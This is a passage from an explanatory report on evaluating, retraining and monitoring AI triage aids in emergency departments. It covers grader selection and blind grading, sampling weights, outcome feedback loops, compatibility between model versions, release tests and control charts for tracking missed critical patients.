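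*Later outcomes*, such as admission or death, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the triage, but, as described earlier, they rely on hindsight and miss patients who recover quickly after urgent treatment.

This choice can change who appears to be correct. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses in Istanbul triaged 1,505 children in the spring of 2025. A paediatric specialist assessed each child again within 15 to 30 minutes of arrival, without seeing any test results. The nurses and the specialist agreed on only 53.1% of the children. The study reports a kappa of 0.42, but its table of triage levels yields about 0.35.

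| Reference standard | Nurses' score | Specialists' score |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's level | 100%, by definition | 53.1% |
| Specialist's level | 53.1% | 100%, by definition |
| Outcome: share of the 64 admitted children put at level 2 | At most 77% | 94% |

The specialists put 129 children at level 2, and the nurses put only 48 of them there. If the specialists were right, the nurses under-triaged the other 81. Yet 69 of the 129 went home. The study doesn't break down admissions by the nurse's level, so the totals show only that between 12 and 60 of the 81 children needed a hospital bed. The nurses may have missed as few as 12 sick children and been right to rate the other 69 as less urgent, or they may have missed as many as 60.

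Admission doesn't settle the matter either. Doctors decide whom to admit, so this standard may favour doctors.

Each child saw only one specialist, and the study did not test whether two specialists would have agreed. ChatGPT 4o, an older language model, matched the specialists for 76.1% of the children, so it appears far better than the nurses. But this shows only that its triage levels resembled those of one group of doctors, not that they were correct.

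A panel that sees only the arrival data is probably the best main standard for grading an aid, because it judges the same decision that the aid and the nurse faced. Outcomes are a useful check on the panel, which is missing something if many of the patients it places at level 4 end up in intensive care.

### Whether experience makes a better grader

Hospitals have a reason to be cautious about using their most experienced nurses to grade the aid, though they are the natural choice. *The effect of emergency department nurse experience on triage decision making* (2022) compared nurses' ESI levels with where patients went next, using 18,321 records from a large Israeli hospital. Experienced nurses over-triaged fewer of the patients who could wait than less experienced nurses did, but they under-triaged more of the urgent ones.

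If experienced nurses have the same tendency when they grade, a panel of only veterans would mark some correct level 2 recommendations as over-triage, and a model trained on those grades would become less cautious. The tendency may be weaker when nurses review charts at a desk than when they triage a queue, but the study did not test this. A panel with a mix of experience levels is still a simple precaution. The hospital can also give every grader the same set of cases at the start and compare how often each one chooses the more urgent level.

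Working in triage doesn't guarantee accurate grades either. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss triage nurses under-triaged 26.8% of the written cases and over-triaged 13.6%. This is apparently the test with the 59.6% score mentioned earlier.

Having two people grade each case and a third settle disagreements helps less than one might expect if the graders are weak. Suppose each is right with probability *p*, their mistakes are unrelated, and each case has only one tempting wrong answer. The final grade is then right with probability:

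*p*² × (3 − 2*p*)

Combining the grades of people who are each right 60% of the time raises accuracy only to 65%, compared with 90% for people who are each right 80% of the time. Choosing and training good graders therefore comes before adding more of them. Moon and colleagues required at least seven years in emergency care and tested their three candidates on nine written cases. The candidates agreed closely, but this doesn't show that they were correct.

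Grades can also depend on the grader's clinical background. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested two language-model triage tools designed for patients to use. Two critical care clinicians gave the better tool an average of 5.75 out of 6. Two emergency physicians gave it 5.41, even though they could see the earlier scores. They marked it lower mainly on how cautious and trustworthy it was. People without clinical training rated how the tools communicated, and their scores bore almost no relation to the clinicians'.

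### What grading only disagreements misses

If staff grade only the cases in which the nurse overrode the aid, nobody reviews those in which the nurse and the aid made the same mistake, because there was no override. Overrides are still the easiest cases to select, since they are already marked in the log.

In the earlier example of 1,000 high-risk patients, the nurse and the aid disagreed about 210, and the aid was wrong about 90 of them. Both were wrong about another 90. A department that graded every disagreement would find only half of the aid's 180 errors. The errors it missed would probably be the more dangerous half, because the nurse did not correct them. The department would also find the aid right in only 57% of the graded cases, although the aid was right about 82% of all patients.

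The results can be even less representative when staff choose which cases to send for review. Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026), in *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, studied a telephone line in the American Midwest where nurses use software to decide how soon a caller needs care. From October 2020 to July 2024, the nurses could ask an emergency doctor for a second opinion. The doctors changed 44% of 15,196 recommendations, lowering the urgency of 34% and raising the urgency of 10%.

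The 44% figure is not the software's error rate, because the doctors heard only about the calls that nurses referred. The line now takes more than 400,000 calls a year. The health system had encouraged nurses to refer calls when the software advised immediate care, and the software had initially given that advice in 73% of the reviewed calls. Doctors had much more room to lower such recommendations than to raise them.

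Doctors also changed some of the software's advice for reasons that had little to do with the caller's condition. If the software advised a visit within four hours and the clinic was about to close, the doctor had to choose between the emergency department and a longer wait. Such a change would look like an error by the software on a grading form unless the doctor recorded the reason.

The doctors' changes were not necessarily right either. Of the callers they downgraded, 32% still went to an emergency department within 72 hours, and 92% of those were discharged home. Among upgraded callers who went, 88.5% were discharged home, so discharge hardly distinguishes the two groups. Fogelson and colleagues did not measure deaths, intensive care admissions or missed diagnoses.

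### A random sample, graded blind

The remedy is to grade a random sample that includes agreements:

1. The hospital draws some visits at random from the disagreements and some from the agreements, and records how many there were of each.
2. Two graders see only what the nurse could have known on arrival. They do not see her level, the aid's recommendation, the outcome or each other's grades.
3. If they choose different levels, a third grader, who is also blind to these details, settles the matter.
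4. The graders then see the aid's recommendation and the outcome, and record the kind of error and any missing information. They cannot change the level they chose earlier.

In this example, with invented numbers, the department has 6,000 visits in a month.

| | Visits | Graded | Aid wrong in sample | Estimated errors in all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and aid disagreed | 600 | 100 | 40 | 240 |
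| Nurse and aid agreed | 5,400 | 200 | 10 | 270 |
| Total | 6,000 | 300 | 50 | 510 |

The aid was wrong in about 8.5% of visits, and the nurse agreed with it in more than half of those. Dividing the 50 errors by the 300 sampled visits would overstate the error rate at 17%, because disagreements make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of all visits.

The estimate of 270 shared errors is rough because it rests on only 200 graded agreements. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 110 to 430, and grading 800 agreements would halve that range. A sample of 300 may also include only a handful of critically ill patients, so the hospital should draw extra cases from patients who later needed critical care and weight them in the same way.

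The main drawback of grading is the time it takes. If each grade takes five minutes, two grades for each of 300 visits take 50 hours a month, not counting the third grader's time. A small department might need to spread that work over three months.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of advice from the language model GPT-4o at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The advice covered diagnosis and treatment, not triage. Thirty trained doctors graded 1,469 randomly chosen consultations in which clinicians had asked for it.

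They found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, and clinicians had followed it at least partly in 67. In another 362, a clinician had continued with a risky plan despite helpful advice from the model. A review of only the cases where clinicians changed their notes would have missed those 362. Follow-up records showed no patients harmed by the potentially harmful advice.

The team prepared its graders more carefully than most hospitals would. Each attended a half-day workshop and then graded 30 practice records whose answers four senior reviewers had already agreed on. Graders worked in batches of 30, and the team limited the number of batches to prevent fatigue. The practice test may have been too easy, though. Graders could pass with up to half their answers one step away from the agreed ones, and all 30 graders passed.

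A second, blinded grader reviewed only a random 10% of the consultations, so most grades were one doctor's opinion. This mattered most for the rarest findings. One doctor supplied 10 of the 37 "major" safety concerns, when an even split would have been about one per doctor. When the team later audited the major concerns, many turned out to be matters of judgement. An emergency department that can't assign two graders to every case should at least get a second opinion on every serious error.

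Published agreement figures can also make graders seem more reliable than they are. In Heerschap and colleagues' study, the two critical care clinicians' ratings of the better tool were within one point of each other 98.5% of the time but identical only 67.9% of the time. They gave the tool nearly full marks on almost everything, which left little room to disagree. A third person stepped in only when their ratings differed by three points or more. That rule would be too loose for triage, where a one-level difference, from 2 to 3, can mean hours in the waiting room.

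Software could do some of the checking. Griot and colleagues suggest using a second model to look for unsafe answers, alongside random sampling. Heerschap and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to grade the same outputs as the clinicians, and its scores correlated only weakly with theirs, at about 0.19 on average. The clinicians' uniformly high marks would have lowered that figure, and a newer model may do better. For now, a language model could suggest extra cases for people to grade, if the hospital keeps those cases separate from the random sample.

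## Turning grades and outcomes into a retrained model

Retraining means fitting a model again on newer or corrected cases and releasing the result as a new version. No hospital seems to have published an account of retraining a live triage aid on its staff's grades. The closest example is KATE, for which clinicians corrected thousands of triage levels as training data, but these came from old records rather than KATE's live output. Methods exist for every step from graded cases to a new version. Most of the evidence on how retraining goes wrong comes from simulations with intensive care records.

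### Combining conflicting grades

Training a model requires one label per case, but two graders often disagree. A majority vote can't settle a tie, and with three graders it lets two weak ones outvote a good one. Treating the most senior grader as always right is no better, because when that person is mistaken, the hospital would count the graders who correctly disagreed as wrong.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed weighting each person's answer by that person's reliability, even when nobody knows the true answers. Suppose two graders disagree about whether a patient was high-risk, meaning he belonged at level 1 or 2. About 20% of the graded patients are high-risk. Grader A (sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.9) says he was, and Grader B (sensitivity 0.7, specificity 0.8) says he wasn't.

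1. If he was high-risk, the chance of getting this pair of answers is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
2. If he wasn't, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
3. Multiplying by how common each kind of patient is gives 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 and 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064.
4. The probability that he was high-risk is 0.048 ÷ (0.048 + 0.064) ≈ 43%.

The probability has more than doubled from 20%, despite B's disagreement, because A raises few false alarms.

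| Grader A | Grader B | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | High-risk | 88% |
| High-risk | Not | 43% |
| Not | High-risk | 16% |
| Not | Not | 2% |

A hospital doesn't know its graders' sensitivities in advance, so the method has to estimate them. It starts with a rough answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and works out how often each grader differs from it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability for each case, as above, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" procedure. With five triage levels, the method estimates a table of error rates for each grader, so it can correct for someone who often puts level 2 patients at level 3 but rarely does the reverse.

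Two graders are too few to estimate all this from scratch. Their yes-or-no answers give only three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of high-risk patients, two sensitivities and two specificities. Three graders who assess the same cases give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough. A department that normally uses two graders per case could therefore have all its graders assess one shared set of cases first.

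The method also assumes that graders err independently. If B had copied A's answer of "high-risk", the right probability would be 67%, but the calculation would still give 88%. Experienced nurses who all tend to under-triage would cause the same problem, and the method would rate them as excellent graders because they agree with one another.

### Training with soft labels and weights

The developer could round 43% down to "not high-risk", but this would throw away information. Among 100 patients with the same pair of grades, about 43 would be high-risk, and the model would learn that none of them were. A soft label keeps the probability. A common training loss, the penalty that the software tries to minimise across all cases, is then:

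loss = −*w* × [*q* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *q* is the soft label, *p* is the model's estimate and *w* is the weight of the case. For this patient, with a weight of 1, an estimate of 10% gives a loss of 1.05 and an estimate of 90% gives 1.36. The loss is lowest, at 0.68, when the estimate is 43%.

The weight corrects for uneven sampling. A case that had a 5% chance of being graded counts 20 times, because it represents 20 similar visits. In the earlier example, the nurse and the aid disagreed on 600 of the month's 6,000 visits. If the department grades every disagreement and 5% of the 5,400 agreements, it has 600 cases with a weight of 1 and 270 with a weight of 20. The weights add up to 6,000, the total number of visits. Without weighting, disagreements would make up 69% of the training data but only 10% of real visits.

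Large weights make the results less stable, since one wrong grade among the agreements counts 20 times. For estimating an overall average, the 870 graded cases are worth only about 330 drawn evenly:

(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 6,000² ÷ 108,600 ≈ 331

If the department never grades cases where staff agreed with the aid, weighting can't correct for the gap, because those cases had no chance of being selected. Lenders have a similar problem, since they learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, 2026) shows that retraining only on approved applicants can bias the model, and proposes assuming the worst plausible outcome for the rest. In a lending experiment, this came close to the results of training with every label. For an emergency department, though, grading a few of the agreed cases is much simpler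 than guessing what they would have shown.

If developers want the new version to miss fewer critically ill patients, training it for accurate risks and lowering the threshold is better than giving those patients extra weight. Extra weight ruins calibration. For example, a weight of 20 multiplies the odds the model learns by 20, which turns a true risk of 5% into an estimate of about 51%.

### Why outcomes mislead once the aid is in use

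Outcomes take less work to collect than grades because the hospital already records them. Outcomes from before the aid goes live reflect ordinary triage, but later ones partly reflect how staff acted on the aid's warnings.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with the same age, complaint and vital signs. Under ordinary triage, 8% would need critical care. The aid puts all of them at level 2, since its threshold is 5%, and nurses accept the recommendation for 750. Early treatment then prevents two-thirds of the critical care admissions among those 750.

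| Nurse's decision | Patients | Would need critical care under ordinary triage | Actually need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts level 2 | 750 | 60 | 20 |
| Keeps level 3 | 250 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 40 (4%) |

The 40 patients whom early treatment kept out of intensive care look like false alarms in the records. A model retrained on these outcomes would estimate a 4% risk and put the next 1,000 such patients at level 3. They would wait, about 80 would need critical care, and the next version would raise the estimate again. This example assumes a generous benefit from early treatment, which no study has measured for a triage aid. A smaller benefit would lower the estimate less, but the retrained model would still underestimate the risk.

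In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. They argue that refitting isn't always the best response, and would rather include the treatment in the model and monitor the model's performance closely.

Even simple warning systems can have this effect on the data. In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tested two single measurements as predictors of death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Age predicted deaths far better than haemoglobin, which did no better than chance. Low haemoglobin can mean dangerous bleeding, which doctors can treat, but they can't treat a patient's age. A model trained on such records could therefore prioritise patients who will deteriorate regardless of care over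 those whom prompt care would save. The comparison is deliberately crude, and haemoglobin might be a weak predictor for other reasons too, but it shows why developers shouldn't drop a warning sign from a triage model just because that sign no longer predicts bad outcomes.

Counting every false alarm as a patient saved would be equally wrong. Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of alerts for acute kidney injury. In both, doctors changed their treatment but patients did no better. At non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group. A hospital therefore needs separate evidence that acting on the aid's warnings helps patients before it attributes a fall in the aid's accuracy to successful treatment.

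### How much damage retraining could do

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the problem with the records of 130,000 patients in two American hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided a Boston hospital's intensive care records into ten periods. They trained a model to predict deaths using one period's records, then applied it to the next period. They then changed some of the deaths it had correctly predicted into survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warnings, and retrained the model on the altered records. After each retraining, they reset the threshold so that the model predicted 90% of deaths.

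Performance fell even when warnings saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had predicted. After one retraining, specificity was 0.27 and the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.44 and 0.82 when nobody acted on the warnings. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 when nobody acted, 0.48 when warnings saved 5% and 0.41 when they saved 50%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the triage example. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), the published version, reports a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining.

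Surprisingly, saving one patient in 20 does more than half as much damage as saving one in two, probably because the simulation also included neglect. Vaid and colleagues assumed that staff would neglect some patients with reassuring predictions, so they changed 1% of the correctly predicted survivals into deaths. If 100 of 1,000 patients would normally die, saving 5% of the predicted deaths removes four or five. At a specificity of 0.44, neglect adds about four deaths among patients who looked safe. A model that has to catch 90% of deaths then needs a lower threshold to include some of these. The results at the 5% level therefore combine the effects of saving patients and neglecting them. Without the neglect, saving patients would probably do less harm.

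One hospital tool can also contaminate another's training data. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicted kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When warnings from the kidney model prevented half of the outcomes it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, though its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. A triage aid's developer should therefore ask which other alerts, such as those for sepsis, were running when the hospital recorded its outcomes.

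Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies, giving the model a record of whether staff acted on an earlier prediction and removing the affected patients, but neither fully restored performance. Models given the extra information tended to rely on it too heavily and then did worse on new patients. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports that, in a more abstract simulation, giving the model the earlier prediction could improve accuracy dramatically. It also warns that developers could use such a model to steer people towards a chosen outcome. In triage, that might be acceptable if the outcome is survival, but not if it is a shorter queue.

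### Keeping some outcomes clean

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding risk scores for a random group of patients and training the next version of the model on their data. In an emergency department, the aid would hide its scores for, say, 5% of arrivals, and nurses would triage those patients as usual. Their outcomes would still reflect the risk under ordinary triage.

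A hospital can't get the same result from patients for whom nurses rejected the recommendation. A nurse who keeps someone at level 3 has usually seen a reason to, such as the patient chatting and walking around, so this group is healthier than its recorded data suggest. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues rule out using people who received a score but no treatment.

Patients in the holdout lose any benefit of the aid. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), which proposed the same idea earlier, calls for careful thought about the ethics. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that having no holdout can be less ethical, because every patient then gets recommendations from a biased model. Their argument depends on the score being useful and on risks changing over time, so a hospital should check both before withholding the aid from any patients.

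A more practical obstacle is the small number of patients. In a department with 150 arrivals a day, a 5% holdout is about 2,700 patients a year, and if 1% of them are critically ill, it includes only about 27 critically ill patients. That might be enough to reveal a large calibration error, but it is far too few to train a new model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost of this approach can grow with the two-thirds power of the number of patients, so having eight times as many patients may raise it only about fourfold. Several hospitals could therefore share a holdout if their patients are similar.

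Months of using the aid may also change how a nurse triages, in which case her decisions for the holdout patients aren't quite ordinary triage. Departments still waiting their turn in a staggered rollout would avoid this problem, and they can supply outcomes the aid hasn't influenced without taking it away from anyone.

Blind grades offer another way around this problem. If a patient arrives with a systolic blood pressure of 82 and recovers after prompt fluids, the outcome suggests a false alarm, but a grader who sees only the arrival data will still put that patient at level 2. Grades are therefore most valuable for patients whose treatment could have changed the outcome. Outcomes recorded before the aid went live can still supply much of the remaining training data.

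### When graders teach the aid its own errors

The same loop can also make a wrong prediction look right. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on old records estimates a 9% chance for transplant patients with severe lung failure. They are refused the artificial lung and die, and the next version of the model, trained on those deaths, estimates their chance at 0%, even if the treatment has since improved.

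Triage rarely decides whether someone gets treatment, so loops this extreme are unlikely. Admission is more vulnerable to feedback because a patient assigned level 2 may get a monitored bed and more tests, which could lead a doctor to admit someone who would otherwise have gone home. That admission would then count as a correct prediction when the model is retrained.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a loop with 31,269 intensive care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, they changed the patient's record to a death. They then updated the model and repeated the process. When doctors always trusted the model, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged kept rising from an initial 20%. Regular updates worked better than leaving the model alone when the data were clean,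 but with the loop present, a model not updated since 1997 did better than one retrained every year.

In one of these experiments, false alarms multiplied but the AUC hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

Adam and colleagues describe their scenario as a worst case, and in practice a doctor who believes a wrong prediction doesn't always cause a death. But the simulation fits staff grades rather well. If the aid wrongly recommends level 3 and a grader sees this and accepts it without much thought, the mistake immediately becomes the label, even if the patient is unaffected.

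In the earlier example, the aid is right about 820 of 1,000 high-risk patients. If graders who work blind would catch all 180 errors, but graders who have seen the recommendation accept half of them, the second group's labels put 90 high-risk patients into the training data at level 3 or lower. The aid also appears to be right about 910 patients, so its measured accuracy rises from 82% to 91% even though the aid hasn't improved.

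If both graders have seen the recommendation, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Combining their grades with the Dawid-Skene method makes this worse, because the method treats their agreement as strong evidence that a grade is correct.

Using the nurse's final triage level as the training label has the same weakness. KATE's developer can avoid it by using the nurse's first level instead, but a hospital with TriageGO needs separate blind grades.

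Some of the precautions Adam and colleagues tested would suit a triage aid. False alarms rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model less, and when each update used all the data collected so far, including the original training records. Updating only on the newest cases was much worse. It therefore makes sense to keep the records from before the aid went live, even if they are somewhat out of date.

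Dropping every case the model had flagged would be a poor choice for triage, although it worked best in their simulation, almost as well as removing only the incorrect labels. If an aid flags 80% of critically ill patients, its new training data would lose those patients and keep mainly the ones it had missed. It is better to record what each grader had seen, train on the blind grades and use the others only to find cases worth reviewing.

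### Recalibrating, retraining, fine-tuning or adding cases

A hospital doesn't always need a completely new model. The right update depends on what the grades show is wrong.

| Update | What changes | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The size of the risk estimates | Needs relatively few cases | Can't correct a misread complaint or a missed risk factor |
| Retraining a risk model | Potentially every prediction | Can learn new patterns | New errors among patients the old version got right |
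| Fine-tuning a language model | The model's internal settings | Can learn how local nurses write | May memorise the cases or lose earlier abilities |
| Adding cases to a retrieval library | The past cases the model can consult | Quick to add and remove | One bad grade can affect many similar patients |

Recalibration adjusts the estimates with a simple formula:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

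If the model has been giving everyone half the correct odds, setting *a* to ln 2 and *b* to 1 doubles those odds. The man with abdominal pain whose risk of surgery was estimated at 3.5% instead of 7% would then have an estimated risk of 6.8%, enough to return him to level 2. The ranking of patients stays the same as long as *b* is positive. But recalibration needs clean outcomes as much as retraining does, or it will correct the risks in the wrong direction.

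Retraining is worth considering when the model has the right information but uses it badly, though it takes a lot of data. Clinicians reviewed 19,652 records when correcting KATE's training data, and a department that grades 300 visits a month would need more than five years to grade that many. In practice, a developer would add the new grades to a large set of older records.

Retraining can't supply information that the aid doesn't receive, such as the swollen lips of a patient with a severe allergic reaction. A language model can use that detail if the nurse writes it down. Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on local cases, might teach it that "lips up, voice hoarse" describes an emergency. But a model can easily memorise a few hundred graded cases, as URGENTIAPARSE's results in Lille showed. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new cases don't exercise, which engineers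 call catastrophic forgetting. A model tuned mainly on adults with chest pain might become worse with feverish babies, so the release tests have to include the kinds of patients that the update didn't focus on.

A system like MECR-RAG looks up similar past visits before choosing a triage level, so staff can add corrected cases without changing the language model itself. The next time someone arrives with swollen lips, the system could find the case of the woman with the allergic reaction. Staff can inspect the case that influenced a recommendation and remove it if the grade was wrong. Removing one patient's data from a trained model is harder. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of how to run machine learning in healthcare, notes that the simplest method is to retrain from scratch without that data, which can be slow and expensive.

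For a language model that already looks up past cases, adding corrected cases is probably the best place to start. The effect may be narrow, because a case helps only if the search finds it and the model follows it. It can also be too broad, since one case of a severe headache that turned out to be harmless could lead the model to rate the next ten patients with severe headaches as less urgent. Each added case therefore needs the same blind grading as a training case, and the hospital should retest the system after a batch, as it would after any other update.

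### Testing the new version before release

The new version must be tested on cases not used to build it. The developer should set these aside before combining grades or choosing a model, and keep all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split. Some of the test cases should come from after the training period, because the new version will be used on future patients. Blind graders should supply the answers, and the weights for uneven sampling apply here too.

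Test cases also become less reliable as a developer reuses them to choose between versions. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions and each score has an independent random error of about one percentage point, the highest-scoring one will appear nearly two points better than it really is. Testing the chosen version on a final set of cases that the developer can use only once avoids this error.

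Outcomes can mislead developers as much in testing as in training. If early treatment has prevented some of them, a model that rates treatable patients as low risk can score higher than one that flags them. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, show that pooling treated and untreated patients from a randomised trial can lead developers to choose the worse of two models. Using only the untreated group avoids this bias but wastes data, so they developed a way of reweighting the treated group. This method identified the better model more reliably in experiments on invented and real data. But it requires treatment to be assigned at random, and most hospitals that already use an aid assign it by the aid's threshold instead.

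A higher total score isn't enough either. The table compares two versions on 2,000 test cases, with invented counts.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,540 | 60 | 1,600 |
| Old version wrong | 140 | 260 | 400 |
| Total | 1,680 | 320 | 2,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but the new version misjudges 60 patients whom the old one got right. A nurse who has learned that the aid is reliable with such patients has no reason to check it more carefully.

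Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, call this a problem of compatibility. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, here 1,540 of 1,600, or 96%. In their example, a doctor has learned to trust a model's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the model's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and the doctor follows the wrong predictions.

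They tested the idea with online workers, who played a game in which they had to decide whether objects were defective. Players could either accept an AI's advice or work out the right answer at a cost. They lost four times as much for accepting wrong advice as they earned for accepting right advice. The AI was right 80% of the time, and players gradually learned which objects it got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new errors, they scored lower than players whose AI had never improved, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

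A triage nurse would probably take much longer than the players to notice that the aid had changed, because the players saw the result of each decision at once. But unlike the players, she has expertise and can examine the patient.

Ordinary retraining can produce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained one model to predict hospital deaths on 200 cases and another on 5,000. With logistic regression, a simple statistical method, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the second model was correct on only 40% of the cases the first had predicted correctly. With a small neural network, the figure was 76%. Updates to a mature triage aid should introduce fewer new errors, because a model trained on only 200 cases has more room to change, but the only way to confirm this is to count the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

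Developers can reduce the number of new errors by adding an extra penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger *λ* makes the new version more consistent with the old one. In these experiments, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a large one reduced accuracy more. The penalty depends on knowing which cases the old version got right, so if graders have copied its errors, the penalty will preserve them too. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) extends the idea to models that rank patients by risk, which is closer to what TriageGO does before it applies thresholds.

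Not all new errors matter equally. If 50 of the 60 patients moved from level 4 to level 3, the department gets a little busier. If 20 of them dropped from level 2 to level 3, a senior clinician should look at each case before release. The hospital might set limits like these in advance:

| Test | What would block the release |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity for patients graded level 1 or 2 | A fall larger than a margin agreed beforehand |
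| Share of all patients put at level 1 or 2 | More than the department can treat promptly |
| Calibration by age, sex and ethnic group | Clear underestimates of risk for any group |
| New errors that lower urgency | Any unexplained drop from a correct level 1, or a cluster among similar patients |
| A fixed set of dangerous presentations, such as severe allergic reactions | Any failure the old version didn't make |

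The hospital needs to check what share of patients a new version flags, even if the threshold stays the same, because its risk estimates may be distributed differently. With a 5% threshold, a small upward shift in those estimates could move hundreds more patients into level 2.

A test comparing two versions of the model needs many cases, because only the patients on whom the versions differ help show which is better. If the versions differ on 200 of 2,000 patients, and one does better on 140 and the other on 60, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. With a tenth as many cases, the split would be 14 to 6, which could easily be chance. But grading 2,000 cases twice, at five minutes per grade, takes about 333 hours, so several hospitals may have to share the work.

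A version that passes should still run silently for a while, and regulators may need to approve the change. Nurses should then learn what has changed before they see the first new recommendation. A few real examples from the 60 new errors would be more useful to them than hearing that accuracy has risen by four points.

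## Controlling errors and approving changes after release

A version that passes every test can still go wrong months later. A new monitor may send readings in a different unit, winter may bring sicker patients, or nurses may gradually stop checking the recommendations. A hospital therefore needs to keep counting errors after release and decide in advance who can switch the aid off.

### What to count each week

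Five counts cover most of what can go wrong.

| Count | How to calculate it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missed critical patients | Share of patients needing critical care or emergency surgery whose final level was 3, 4 or 5 | A less accurate aid, or less careful supervision |
| False escalations | Share of all patients who were at level 1 or 2 but needed neither | A threshold that is too low, or more cautious nurses |
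| Calibration | Actual number of critical patients ÷ sum of the predicted risks | New kinds of patients, new treatments or a data fault |
| Missing inputs | Share of visits without each vital sign or complaint | A broken connection, or nurses too busy to measure |
| Overrides | Share of disagreements, with upward and downward changes separate | A less accurate aid, tired staff or better judgement |

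The hospital should count missed critical patients twice, once using the nurse's final triage level and once using the aid's recommendation. If the aid alone would have missed 16 and the nurses missed 10, the nurses are correcting some of the aid's errors. If the nurses' count later rises towards the aid's, the nurses may have stopped correcting those errors.

Checking calibration takes more than a week of data. If the predicted risks for one week add up to 60 critical patients, the actual number could range from about 37 to 83 by chance alone. Over four weeks, the range narrows to within about 20% of the prediction.

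An analyst can prepare these figures, but a triage nurse and an emergency doctor should review them too. The analyst will notice that oxygen readings are missing, while the nurse may know that the department changed its monitors on Tuesday. Software changes can wait for a monthly meeting with the developer and the hospital's patient safety lead, but the senior nurse on any shift needs the authority to suspend the aid immediately.

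### Why a weekly chart can miss a real change

A control chart plots a count over time, with limits that chance alone will seldom cross. Suppose a group of hospitals has 60 critical patients a week and usually misses 17% of them, which was the rate in the Yale study after nurses began using TriageGO. The customary upper limit is three standard errors above the usual rate:

0.17 + 3 × √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.32

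Nineteen missed patients in one week would cross the limit. If nothing has changed, that will happen by chance about once in five years.

Suppose the true rate rises to 25%, or about five more missed patients a week. The chance of reaching 19 in any one week is then about 15%, so the group would take nearly seven weeks on average to notice the rise, with a one-in-five chance of still not noticing after ten. Nurses at Yale's departments missed about 21% before they had the aid. A group at 25% could therefore be doing worse than it would without the software, even while every point on its chart looked normal.

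A rise is even harder to detect in a single department. With ten critical patients a week, the upper limit is 53%, and a rise to 25% would take about a year to show up.

### Shortening the delay

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from several weeks. In this example the group expects about 10 misses a week at the usual rate and 15 at the higher one, so it subtracts a number roughly midway between them:

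new total = old total + patients missed this week − 12.5

If the total falls below zero, the group resets it to zero. If the total passes 8, the group investigates.

| Week | Missed, out of 60 | Share missed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 27% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 22% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 28% | 10.0 |

No week reaches 19, but the total passes 8 in the fourth week. This chart detects a rise to 25% in about four weeks on average, instead of nearly seven, and false alarms are still years apart.

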